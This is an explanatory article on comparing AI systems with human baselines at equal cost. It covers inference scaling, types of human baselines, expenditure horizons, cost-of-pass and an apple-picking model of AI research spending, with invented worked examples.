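# Cost-matched human baselines in judging AI capability and safety claims

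## What is a human baseline, and what does it mean to match one on cost?

A human baseline is the measured or estimated human performance that researchers compare an AI result with. If a program answers 70 of 100 exam questions correctly, that score means little unless we know how people do on the same questions. Developers use human baselines to announce that a system has reached or passed human level. Safety researchers and governments use them to judge whether a system has become dangerous or can take over work that people now do.

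A cost-matched baseline is what people achieve with the same total budget as the AI system. Few studies use one. Most compare the AI with individual experts who work for a fixed number of hours, or with existing human results, without matching costs. Ignoring cost was reasonable when AI systems stopped improving after a few cents' worth of work. It is less reasonable now that an operator can spend more to get better performance, much as an employer can hire eight people instead of one.

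### Models, agents, benchmarks and tokens

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction or text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the word "system" for one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window. An agent is an AI that can plan and carry out a multi-step task with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents can do. Engineers turn a model into an agent by adding software called scaffolding, which lets the model run code, search or keep notes.

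A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same test. FrontierMath, for instance, has 300 mathematics questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that Fields Medalists find hard.

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Running a trained model is called inference, and companies usually charge for it by the token. An agent working on a hard problem can use millions of tokens, including those in its notes, code and failed attempts. The cost also depends on the scaffolding. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks.

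### Why the same system scores higher when it can spend more

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems. Its *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two ways of using extra tokens. One is a longer run, in which an agent trying to break into a test computer, for example, can read the error message from a failed attempt, revise its plan and try again. If the budget runs out before the attempt that would have worked, the evaluator records a failure. The other is to start several separate runs. An agent with a one-in-five chance of solving a problem in each run has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs, provided the runs are independent and there is a way to identify the right answer.

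Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the gain is slower than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites evidence that the share of problems a model solves at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of runs. The gain can still be large. In its survey of capability measures, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, quotes figures showing that AlphaCode, an early program for solving programming-contest problems, solved close to 0% of problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

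AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher budget, a run still cost only around $10 on average and always less than $60. A low cap lowers success most on long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

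More spending does not help on every test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models ten times the usual token budget on a dozen FrontierMath problems and saw an average gain of about 12 percentage points, with wide variation. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a far larger budget increase brought almost no gain. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a model on a small budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The comparison is apt because people also do better with more time and more colleagues. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) had already argued that evaluations of agents must control for cost, and the same argument applies when agents are compared with humans.

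### The baselines in use

Some studies compare AI with one typical person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. For technical work, studies more often compare AI with one expert, in practice the average of several. The result depends heavily on which experts are chosen. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has collected published human scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 81%, while people with the same level of training in other fields scored 22%. Experts recruited by OpenAI scored 70%, so a model that scores 75% is above or below "expert level" depending on which group of experts is used.

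The term "best expert" is no more exact. In *MANBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about text and images, the best human was the top scorer among the people tested, a 21-year-old student. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had at least two experts attempt each of eight AI research tasks and kept the best attempt on each, so its baseline is a composite of several people. *SEER* (2025), a test of finding evidence of emotion in text, took the best of three crowd workers separately for each item. The human baseline for the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder.

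The "best human" in *SEER* is close to a pooled human score, which credits a group with every problem that at least one member or team solved, even if the members never met. A team score comes from people who work together and submit one set of answers. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports both kinds of score from a 2025 competition, in which about forty strong mathematics students and subject specialists formed eight teams and spent 4.5 hours on 23 questions. The average team solved 19% of the questions, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, and the eight teams' pooled score was 35%.

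Epoch AI considered the pooled figure too generous to the humans, because they had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. The objection is fair, but giving both sides the same number of attempts would not give them the same budget. Forty people for 4.5 hours is 180 hours of labour, or $27,000 at $150 an hour. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so it could presumably have made a great many attempts for $27,000, but the competition does not show how many more problems it would have solved. Neither 19% nor 35% is a cost-matched baseline. *Soohak* (2026), a later mathematics benchmark, also lacks one. Only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, beat the pooled score of five human teams on 79 problems, and the paper warns that the teams' hours and the models' token budgets are not directly comparable.

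The historical record is what people had achieved before the AI system arrived. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) takes its "human best" from the top of the public leaderboard on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, or from the best published result. Such records are easy to look up, but they seldom include the cost of achieving them. A record may have taken thousands of contestants several months, or one person an afternoon.

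A time-matched baseline is what people achieve in the same number of working hours as the AI system, whatever each side costs. Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison comes close to this. Experts and models each had up to 120 hours of clock time and 40 hours on one specialised chip for running experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts using less than half as much chip time, at about one-thirtieth of their cost per run. With a budget equal to the experts', the model would have had far more to spend, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that it might have done substantially better. Other studies put a time limit only on the people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) draws on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which experts had eight hours to get the best score they could. Their average score became the threshold for the agents.

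The people in a human baseline may also have had help from AI. RE-Bench's experts could use AI tools. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task with a loose four-hour limit, and both could use the coding assistant Claude Code. The benchmark's agent did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks, but that person had an AI assistant available. Jaffe and Sherburn forbade their experts to use AI for designing or interpreting experiments. Studies often don't report whether participants could use AI. Partly because of such omissions, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position*, concluded that claims of "super-human" performance lacked firm support.

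A cost-matched baseline fixes the budget but not how it is spent. The same sum could pay for one expert for two weeks or ten experts for a day. Working out the sum is often the hard part. For example, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* compares a model's cost of $1.90 per puzzle with the $5 per puzzle that human participants received, but participants also received $115 to $150 for turning up.

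### One example, eight baselines

In an invented example, a benchmark has 20 problems whose answers a computer can check for free. An agent solves 12 of them in eight hours at a cost of $10,000. An expert who charges $150 an hour typically solves 8 in an eight-hour day, which costs $1,200. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Baseline | Human effort | Cost | Solved | The agent, with 12, is |
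|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical person | One adult, one day | $200 | 1 | far ahead |
| One expert | One day | $1,200 | 8 | ahead |
| Best expert | Top scorer among eight, one day | $1,200, or $9,600 with the other seven | 11 | ahead |
| Team | Four experts working together, one day | $4,800 | 12 | level |
| Pooled group | Eight experts working separately, one day | $9,600 | 15 | behind |
| Historical record | Best earlier score on the benchmark | Unknown | 10 | ahead |
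| Time-matched expert | One expert, the agent's eight hours | $1,200 | 8 | ahead |
| Cost-matched effort | As many expert days as $10,000 buys | $9,600 | 15 | behind |

The agent did better than one expert, solving 12 problems to the expert's 8, but worse than the same money spent on experts, since eight experts solve 15 between them with $400 left over. The comparison with one expert matters to someone who can find only one and needs the answers tonight, while someone with $10,000 and a choice of whom to hire should care about the cost-matched comparison.

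The pooled group and the cost-matched effort have the same score here only because eight days of expert time happen to cost about as much as the agent. A pool of forty experts might score 18, but it would cost $48,000, so its score would not measure what experts could achieve on the agent's budget.

The comparison depends heavily on how much the sets of problems the experts solve overlap. Eight people who solve 8 problems each produce 64 solutions, but these cover only 15 different problems, so on average more than four people solved each one. Had all eight solved the same 8 problems, the extra $8,400 would have added no solved problems, and the agent would have beaten the group at equal cost. A study that tests one expert and multiplies will therefore get the wrong answer, and so will one that compares average costs. Each solved problem costs $150 for the single expert, about $833 for the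 agent and $640 for the group. The single expert's average is lowest largely because the easiest problems are solved first. The seven further problems that the group solved cost $1,200 each.

A cost-matched result also needs a date, because prices change. If the same run cost $1,000 next year, the agent would still solve 12, but that money would no longer pay for even one full day of an expert's time. The statement about equal money would then be false, although the statement about one expert would still be true.

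The size of the budget can also reverse the result. Suppose the agent had already solved 10 problems after spending $1,200. It would then be ahead of people at that budget and behind them at $10,000. METR (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared agents and people by dollars spent in a contest to shorten the training of a small language model. The agents that made real progress were ahead of human labour at small budgets, but they lost this advantage by about $3,000. The budget at which the advantage ends is called the expenditure horizon, one of several formal measures for such comparisons.

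### Security, science and oversight

Claims of AI advantage that bear on safety mostly concern security, science or oversight, and the human alternative is different in each.

In security, the usual claim is that an AI system finds more software flaws or breaks into more systems than people do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared agents with professionals who attack a client's network with permission. It treated cost as an important difference, using a tester's salary of $125,034 a year as the reference point. When an AI system is compared with the historical record instead, an old flaw it has just found may have survived many expensive reviews, or nobody may ever have paid for one. Researchers study misuse with uplift studies, experiments that compare people who have AI help with people who do not, but the people without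 it rarely get the same money to spend on something else.

Claims about science cover proofs, discoveries and AI research itself. Even if a problem has been open for forty years, few people may have tried to solve it, and they may not have spent long on it. The cost-matched baseline is what a funded group of specialists would have done with the agent's budget.

Oversight means checking what AI systems do, for instance by reading an agent's actions and flagging the harmful ones. An AI reviewer can read everything for what it would cost to have people read only a sample. It may still miss things that a careful person would catch, so the comparison has to be between AI review of everything and human review of the sample that the same money would cover.

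## When is an equal budget the right comparison?

The case for cost-matching rests on opportunity cost, the economist's idea that the real price of anything is what the same money would otherwise have bought. The argument runs as follows:

1. A claim that AI has an advantage over people matters because someone has to decide how to spend money on a task.
2. Money that goes to AI cannot also go to the best alternative.
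3. For most skilled work, the best alternative is to pay skilled people.
4. The human baseline should therefore be what skilled people would achieve with the same money.

METR prefers to match on money rather than time because an AI company can hire another researcher or run more agents from the same budget. Matching on working hours would also leave out too much of the cost. When METR ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to shorten the training of a small language model, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A single run could cost $10,000, and its experiments alone could then cost about as much as two prolific human contributors together had spent on chips for all their records.

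In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) writes the general claim about AI and mathematics as a template with blanks: some tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. Different ways of filling in the blanks give very different claims, and Tao complains that announcements often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost. The human side of the comparison is usually even vaguer.

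### Old problems and missing effort

When AI solves a problem that was open for decades, often little human effort had gone into it, even though the announcement suggests that a great deal had failed. Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, "open" on that list means roughly that at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Tao himself cautions, as The Decoder reports, that many of the easier problems have never been seriously studied.

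Attention alone seems to have made a difference. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, as the website's audience grew. Some were only rediscoveries of old solutions, but even those had gone unnoticed until someone looked.

But a problem's age is no substitute for an estimate of the hours people spent on it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) agree in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for three problems, including the unit distance conjecture, that were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. The historical record shows that people tried hard to solve those three, but it gives very little evidence of effort on most of the others, or on finding an old software flaw in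 code that nobody paid an expert to audit.

### Scarce experts

The argument assumes that money can buy more skilled work, which isn't always possible. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote in a post quoted by the technology news site LWN that finding flaws by reasoning through source code was "bottlenecked on scarce human expertise". In the NanoGPT speedrun, 10 of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the total speedup. A sponsor with twice the money could not have counted on finding ten more people like them, even by offering higher pay.

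This is another good reason to distrust a human baseline that multiplies one expert's output by the budget, but a weaker reason to give up on cost-matching. The researcher can price people at what it would take to hire them, including the search and the wait, and can stop adding expert hours when the supply of experts runs out. If $1 million would secure only three qualified people this year, the baseline is what those three would achieve, plus whatever the remaining money would buy from less qualified people.

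That reply works for a single buyer. One software project can outbid another for a good auditor, but if every project tried this, fees would rise and most projects would still have no auditor. For a claim about a whole field, such as whether AI could review all widely used software, the number of experts matters more than the budget.

### Speed and falling prices

Matching budgets does not account for how long the work takes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's proposal for testing AI against people, treats speed as a separate measure because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. Agents can also work in parallel without the meetings that slow down groups of people.

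When speed matters, the human baseline should be what people could deliver for the same money by the same deadline. A tight deadline can shrink that baseline to almost nothing, because forty people can rarely do in an hour what one person does in a week. Without a real deadline, speed is worth only what the buyer would pay for it. The AI may not be faster, either. METR's $10,000 runs took five days. At $150 an hour, the same money buys about 67 hours of work, which two people could finish in just over four working days.

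Falling AI prices can also make a cost-matched result out of date within a year. This doesn't matter to a company choosing a supplier this month, but a regulator writing rules that will last three years should repeat the comparison at several assumed prices. This is easy if the original study reported tokens, chip time and human hours as well as dollars.

Falling prices do not remove every human advantage, though. In its survey of capability measures, METR (2026) quotes research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the best available performance continues to require higher spending even as any given level of performance gets cheaper. Cheaper tokens also do little for an agent that has run out of ideas. METR thought its NanoGPT runs were inefficient, but judged that lower costs would probably not have raised the largest speedup the agents found.

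### Results that no human budget would buy

Some AI results may be out of reach for people at any price, in which case an equal budget seems irrelevant. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find solutions to all ten would cost roughly $2,000. At $150 an hour, that sum buys about 13 hours of an expert's time, or 80 minutes per problem, and nobody would expect people to solve the problems in that time.

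The equal-budget comparison favours AI here if the $2,000 is the full cost. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because developers seldom disclose the problems on which their systems failed. If a developer tried hundreds of problems to get ten solutions, the cost of those solutions should include the failed attempts.

Even if every cost is counted, an AI's win at $2,000 would not show that people could never have done the same at any price. The evidence for that claim has to be large human efforts that failed. A few famous problems have such a record, but a modest grant might have been enough for people to solve a forgotten one.

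If AI really is ahead at every budget, the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR suggests stating the advantage as a multiple instead, for example that people need fifty times the money to reach the same score. This works only for scores that people can reach. In METR's view, agents that beat people at every budget across frontier AI research would amount to automated AI research by many definitions, including those in many developers' own safety policies. Cost-matching would therefore stop being useful only after it had shown that AI had reached this important threshold.

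### Paying for people and AI together

An equal-budget comparison is most open to criticism when it assumes that the alternative to AI is people working without it, because few employers now face that choice. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers have become so used to working with AI that their performance in 2026 can't be compared with their performance in 2024, and proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next. An engineer hired today will expect to use AI tools, so a baseline of unaided people may represent an option that no employer would pay for.

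*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page of the same name models the team's performance as *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the token or computing budget and *L* is minutes of human time. People alone score *f*(0, *L*), and the AI alone scores *f*(*K*, 0).

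These three scores do not come from equal budgets, because the team has both the human time and the tokens. The difference hardly matters for a chat assistant that costs a few cents, but it matters a great deal for agents that cost thousands of dollars. The cost-matched version uses the amounts of tokens *K* and human time *L* that maximize *f*(*K*, *L*) while *pK* + *wL* = *B*, where *p* is the token price, *w* is the wage and *B* is the fixed budget. Suppose $1,200 buys eight hours of an expert's time. A team that spends $300 of that on tokens can afford only six hours, so the fair comparison is six hours with AI against eight hours without it.

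On average, people working with AI do not outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the team did worse than the better of the two by about a third of a standard deviation. In the same researchers' 2024 analysis, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the team gained when the person was stronger than the AI and lost when the AI was stronger. Chess went through both stages, and Coey (2026) dates the period in which the best AI-assisted players beat both the best people and the best programs from 2005 to around 2014.

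Results vary widely around these averages, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not require the studies to hold spending equal. They also found better results where people and AI divided up the work, though they present this as a lead for further experiments. A team is therefore another way to spend the budget, and it needs to be tested. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) sketches a suitable experiment, which compares four ways of fixing real software issues: a person alone, AI alone, the two working together live, and the two working in turns. Giving each condition the same budget would make this a cost-matched study.

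Kulveit and colleagues, like Haupt and Brynjolfsson, give another reason to test teams. Developers build what benchmarks reward, so benchmarks that set AI against people encourage systems that replace people. Cost-matching doesn't address this worry and may make it worse, because it treats people and AI as rival purchases. This is a reason to fund team benchmarks as well, but employers and regulators still need to know whether people or AI achieve more for the same money. Kulveit and colleagues would still keep standalone tests for quick screening and use trials with real participants, which are slower and more expensive, mainly for systems close to deployment.

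### Which baseline fits which question

| Question | Human baseline | Treatment of cost |
|---|---|---|
| What is the limit of the AI's capability? | The best that people have achieved after a serious effort | Generous budgets on both sides |
| Where does the AI stand in the range of human ability? | A representative sample of adults | Same conditions for both |
| Can the AI replace paid workers? | The workers an employer would otherwise pay, with their usual tools | Cost of reaching the same quality |
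| How should a defender spend a security budget? | The best use of the money on people, alone or with other tools | Equal budgets |
| Does the AI make an actor with limited means more dangerous? | The same actor without the AI | The actor's own means |

Cost-matching can mislead in both directions when the question is the limit of a capability. A low cap may hide what the AI can do, and an expensive success still demonstrates the capability and will probably be cheaper next year. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition, the teams' pooled score is a better guide to people's best performance than their average. Adamczewski and Bloom did not need to recruit anyone because they used 68 unsolved Erdős problems, most of which mathematicians had already given a great deal of attention. They gave five AI models up to $300 per problem, and the best solved 3%. The common cap makes the models comparable,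 but a model that scored zero might still have solved something with $30,000.

Google DeepMind proposes reporting the percentage of a representative sample of adults that each AI system outperforms on each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Equal budgets would add little to this comparison, because its purpose is broader than deciding whether to hire people or use AI. The percentages are therefore little help to an employer choosing between AI and trained staff. Google DeepMind also says that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in the work it will actually do.

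An employer usually needs work of a certain standard, so the useful comparison is between what humans and AI each cost to meet it. If quality above that standard has value, as it does in research, comparing them on equal budgets is the better test.

Defence is the clearest case for equal budgets, because someone responsible for software has a fixed sum and wants as few exploitable flaws as possible to remain. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a single Firefox release. It argued that cheap discovery helps defenders, because an attacker can afford to spend months of costly human effort looking for one flaw. The 271 fixes are a reason to spend on AI rather than auditors only if auditors would have achieved less with the same money.

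An equal-budget comparison can be falsely reassuring when the attacker has limited means. Suppose that an attack costs $5,000 with AI and that a team of specialists could carry it out for $3,000. The specialists' lower price does not make the threat any smaller if the attacker has $5,000 but no specialist would take the job. The right comparison is with what that attacker could do with $5,000 and no AI. The price of expert labour does matter when the attacker is a state agency with its own specialists. Kulveit and colleagues point out that misuse tests are essentially already tests of a human-AI team, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

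## How are performance and spending compared mathematically?

A comparison at equal cost uses two curves, where s_A(x) is the score the agent reaches on a task after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the score people reach with the same budget. The score may be a speedup, the share of a benchmark solved or the probability of solving a single problem. The inverse curves give the cost of reaching a given score, so s_H⁻¹(s) is the smallest budget with which people reach the score s. The budget should cover everything spent on the task, including experiments, tokens and wages.

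In the invented example below, engineers want to speed up a program, and the score is the percentage of all possible improvements they have found. Human labor costs $150 an hour.

| Budget | Agent's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 24 | 10 |
| $3,600 | 50 | 30 |
| $6,900 | 58 | 50 |
| $9,000 | 59 | 59 |
| $20,000 | 60 | 86 |

The agent leads at first, stalls near 60 and falls behind people after $9,000.

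Evaluators can measure such a curve by following one long run and recording the best score so far, or by starting separate runs with different budgets. METR points out that the two methods agree only if the expected budget doesn't change how the work is done. Someone with a week usually plans differently from someone with a day, so the first day of a week-long attempt may understate what a person hired for one day would achieve. Ideally, evaluators tell both people and agents the budget and the scoring rule before they start.

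### Six measures from two curves

METR's survey derives ten measures from curves like these. The six below matter most for comparing agents with people. In the formulas, b is a budget and s is a score the evaluator has chosen.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | s_A(b) and s_H(b) | What each side achieves for b dollars | 50 against 30 at $3,600 |
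| Human-relative cost at a fixed score | s_H⁻¹(s) / s_A⁻¹(s) | How many times as much people must spend to reach s | 1.9 at a score of 50 |
| Binary time horizon, on one task | Pass if s_A(b) ≥ s | Whether the agent reaches a score that takes people a known time | Passes at 30, which takes people 24 hours |
| Continuous time horizon | s_H⁻¹(s_A(b)) | What people would need in order to equal the agent's score | $6,900, or 46 hours, for an agent given $3,600 |
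| Expenditure horizon | Largest x with s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | The largest equal budget at which the agent still matches or beats people | $9,000 |
| Maximum cost saving | Largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | The most money that using the agent can save | About $3,300, after spending $3,600 |

Since the lead can depend on the budget, McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report the whole curve of performance against spending rather than a single score. The high-budget end shows what well-funded actors could do with a model, and the low-budget end shows what it offers to people with little money.

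The size of a lead also depends on the scale. If the score is a probability of success, going from 95% to 100% may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. METR mentions a scale that counts "nines" of reliability, −log₁₀(1 − p), on which 90% scores 1 and 99% scores 2. Switching to that scale changes the gap between two scores. Measures in dollars are a good alternative to prefer because the switch doesn't change the budget at which the curves cross or the cost for either side to reach a given level.

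People who test optimisation algorithms have long weighed the same choice between a fixed budget and a fixed target. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) notes that results at a fixed budget are always well defined, because every real computation has a limited budget. *COCO* (2016), a guide to assessing such algorithms, prefers a fixed target because the result is then an amount of time, which is easy to interpret. The drawback is that an algorithm may never reach the target.

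The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same runs. Opus 5.5 had a 2.3-fold advantage in chip time over Jaffe and Sherburn's experts, but once both had used their full allowance, its gain over a naive starting solution was only 1.14 times theirs. The first figure has doubled about every 3 months for leading models since December 2025, while the second has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. A comparison between two AI methods in *AgentDiscover* (2026) shows a similar difference. One method matched the winner of a programming contest for $22.34, while its strongest rival needed $72.97, but at the full budget its result was only 12% better than the runner-up's.

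Human-relative cost also changes with the score. In the example, people must spend 2.9 times as much as the agent to reach a score of 10, but only 1.1 times as much to reach 59. Above 60 there is no ratio, because the agent never scores that high. The cost ratio is the reciprocal of human-relative cost, so 1.9 becomes about 0.5. A single multiple describes the whole comparison only when multiplying every budget on one curve by the same number produces the other curve. That is unlikely to hold between generations of models either, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models pulled ahead at large budgets by solving harder tasks and by solving tasks more reliably.

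A time horizon combines pass-or-fail results from many tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits the following curve to an agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people take on a task, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero, so the agent succeeds half the time when t = h. For the models in that paper, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%.

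The time t comes only from successful human attempts. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so an agent that fails half the time on such tasks may be no less reliable than people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* places the horizon where the human and AI success curves cross. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

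The continuous version keeps information that pass-or-fail scoring loses. In the example, the agent passes the 24-hour threshold whether it scores 31 or 50, but only a score of 50 equals 46 hours of human work. METR considers the continuous version much more statistically efficient, but it requires several points on the human curve, and evaluators often have only one.

The expenditure horizon and the maximum cost saving both use the two curves, but they measure different things. After spending $1,000, the agent has done work that would have cost $2,700 if people had done it, a saving of $1,700. The saving peaks at $3,300, falls to $1,800 once the agent has spent $6,900, and disappears when spending reaches $9,000. An expenditure horizon of $9,000 therefore doesn't mean that it is worth spending $9,000 on the agent. METR thinks the cost saving reflects economic value somewhat better, but finds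 the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

### Cost-of-pass

A time horizon does not include what the agent spent. The philosopher Toby Ord accounts for spending by dividing the agent's cost on a task at its 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon that spends $30 on a two-hour task has an "hourly" cost of $15. But if $30 pays for one attempt and half the attempts fail, each completed task costs $60 on average.

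Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turn this correction into a general measure:

v = C / R

C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success comes on average after 1/R attempts, so the expected cost of one correct answer, called the cost-of-pass, is C/R. An agent that spends $40 an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of $160. An expert who reliably solves the problem in an hour for $150 is slightly cheaper. If the agent's success rate rises to one half, its cost-of-pass falls to $80. If the rate is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

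Erol and colleagues also define a frontier cost-of-pass, which is the cost-of-pass of the cheapest option for each problem. Suppose the agent's cost-of-pass is $40 on one problem, $160 on a second and infinite on a third, and the expert charges $150 for each. It is cheapest to use the agent for the first problem and the expert for the other two, for a total of $340. The expert alone would cost $450, and the agent alone could not solve the third problem.

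The calculation favours people because it assumes that qualified experts almost always succeed. METR's participants succeeded half the time on the longer tasks. At that rate, an expert who charges $150 an attempt has a cost-of-pass of $300.

Averaging over problems causes a different error. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt cost $40, dividing by an average success rate of one half would give $80 per solution. But a third of the tasks would cost $40 each to solve, and retrying would probably never solve another third. Evaluators should therefore calculate the cost-of-pass for each problem before averaging.

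C should be the money actually spent, because successful runs often stop early. Suppose an evaluator caps ten runs at $40 each, and four succeed after spending $15 on average. The six failures cost $240 and the four successes $60, for an average of $75 per success. Counting the full $40 for every run would give $100. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) uses a formula for expected running time that gives the same $75 when applied to money.

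If a person must check every output, the checking time is added to the drafting time before dividing by the success rate. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, includes a version of this formula in which an expert reviews each draft and the AI tries again after a failure. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives figures for GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes per draft. Each review took 109 minutes, and reviewers preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. Each success therefore took (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or about 291 minutes. The expert needed 404 minutes to do the task from scratch, so using the AI was about 1.4 times as fast, although the AI produced each draft 90 times as fast. Even if every draft were instant and perfect, the process would be at most 3.7 times as fast, because the review alone takes 109 minutes.

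### The apple-picking model

Cost-of-pass suits problems that an agent either solves or doesn't. In research and optimisation, each improvement leaves fewer to find, and an agent that was ahead can fall behind. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this with a robot and a person picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and fast but cannot reach the upper branches.

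The model has three parts:

1. A fixed stock of possible improvements exists. People can find any of them, but agents can find only a share λ, the "low apples".
2. Each extra dollar finds a constant fraction of the improvements that remain within reach. The rate is r_H for people and r_A for agents.
3. Low apples disappear through the work of both, and high apples only through the work of people.

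If x_H is the money spent on people and x_A the money spent on agents, the share of improvements remaining is:

remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term measures the remaining gains, all of which an agent could achieve working alone, and the second measures those it can never achieve alone.

The curves in the earlier example come from this model, with λ = 0.6, an agent rate of 5, a human rate of 1 and spending x in units of $10,000. The agent alone finds a share 0.6(1 − e^(−5x)) of all improvements, and people alone find 1 − e^(−x). The two shares are equal at x ≈ 0.9, which is the expenditure horizon of $9,000.

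A buyer should stop paying for the agent well before that. At the start, a little money spent on the agent finds improvements at a rate of 0.6 × 5 = 3, against 1 for people. The agent's rate then falls as the low apples run out. The next dollar is worth the same on either side when:

3e^(−5x) = 0.6e^(−5x) + 0.4

The left side is the agent's return after it has spent x, and the right side is the return from people, who can still find what is left of the low apples and all of the high ones. The solution is e^(−5x) = 1/6, so x = (ln 6)/5 ≈ 0.36, or about $3,600. The general formula for the switch is:

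switch budget = (1 / r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

This holds only if λr_A is greater than r_H. Otherwise, people give the better return from the first dollar and the agent should get nothing. In the example, the first $3,600 of any budget should go to the agent and the rest to people.

| Budget | Agent alone | People alone | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| $9,000 | 59 | 59 | 71 |
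| $10,000 | 60 | 63 | 74 |
| $20,000 | 60 | 86 | 90 |

The agent and people tie at an equal budget of $9,000, yet a buyer who chose either would give up 12 points. In this model, the cost saving is also largest at the switch budget.

### Why a second run adds so little

A $3,600 run of the agent finds 50 of the 100 possible points of improvement, but only 60 are within the agent's reach. A second $3,600 run therefore adds about 8 points, while people with the same money would find about 15 of the 50 that remain. Running the agent twice from the original program and combining the results gives the same total, because the two runs mostly find the same improvements.

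The first run also changes the expenditure horizon. The agent can now achieve only a fifth of what remains, so its starting rate is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is no better than people's and declines faster. Its expenditure horizon from this new starting point is therefore zero. Even $1,000 of earlier agent work would reduce the horizon from $9,000 to about $6,000.

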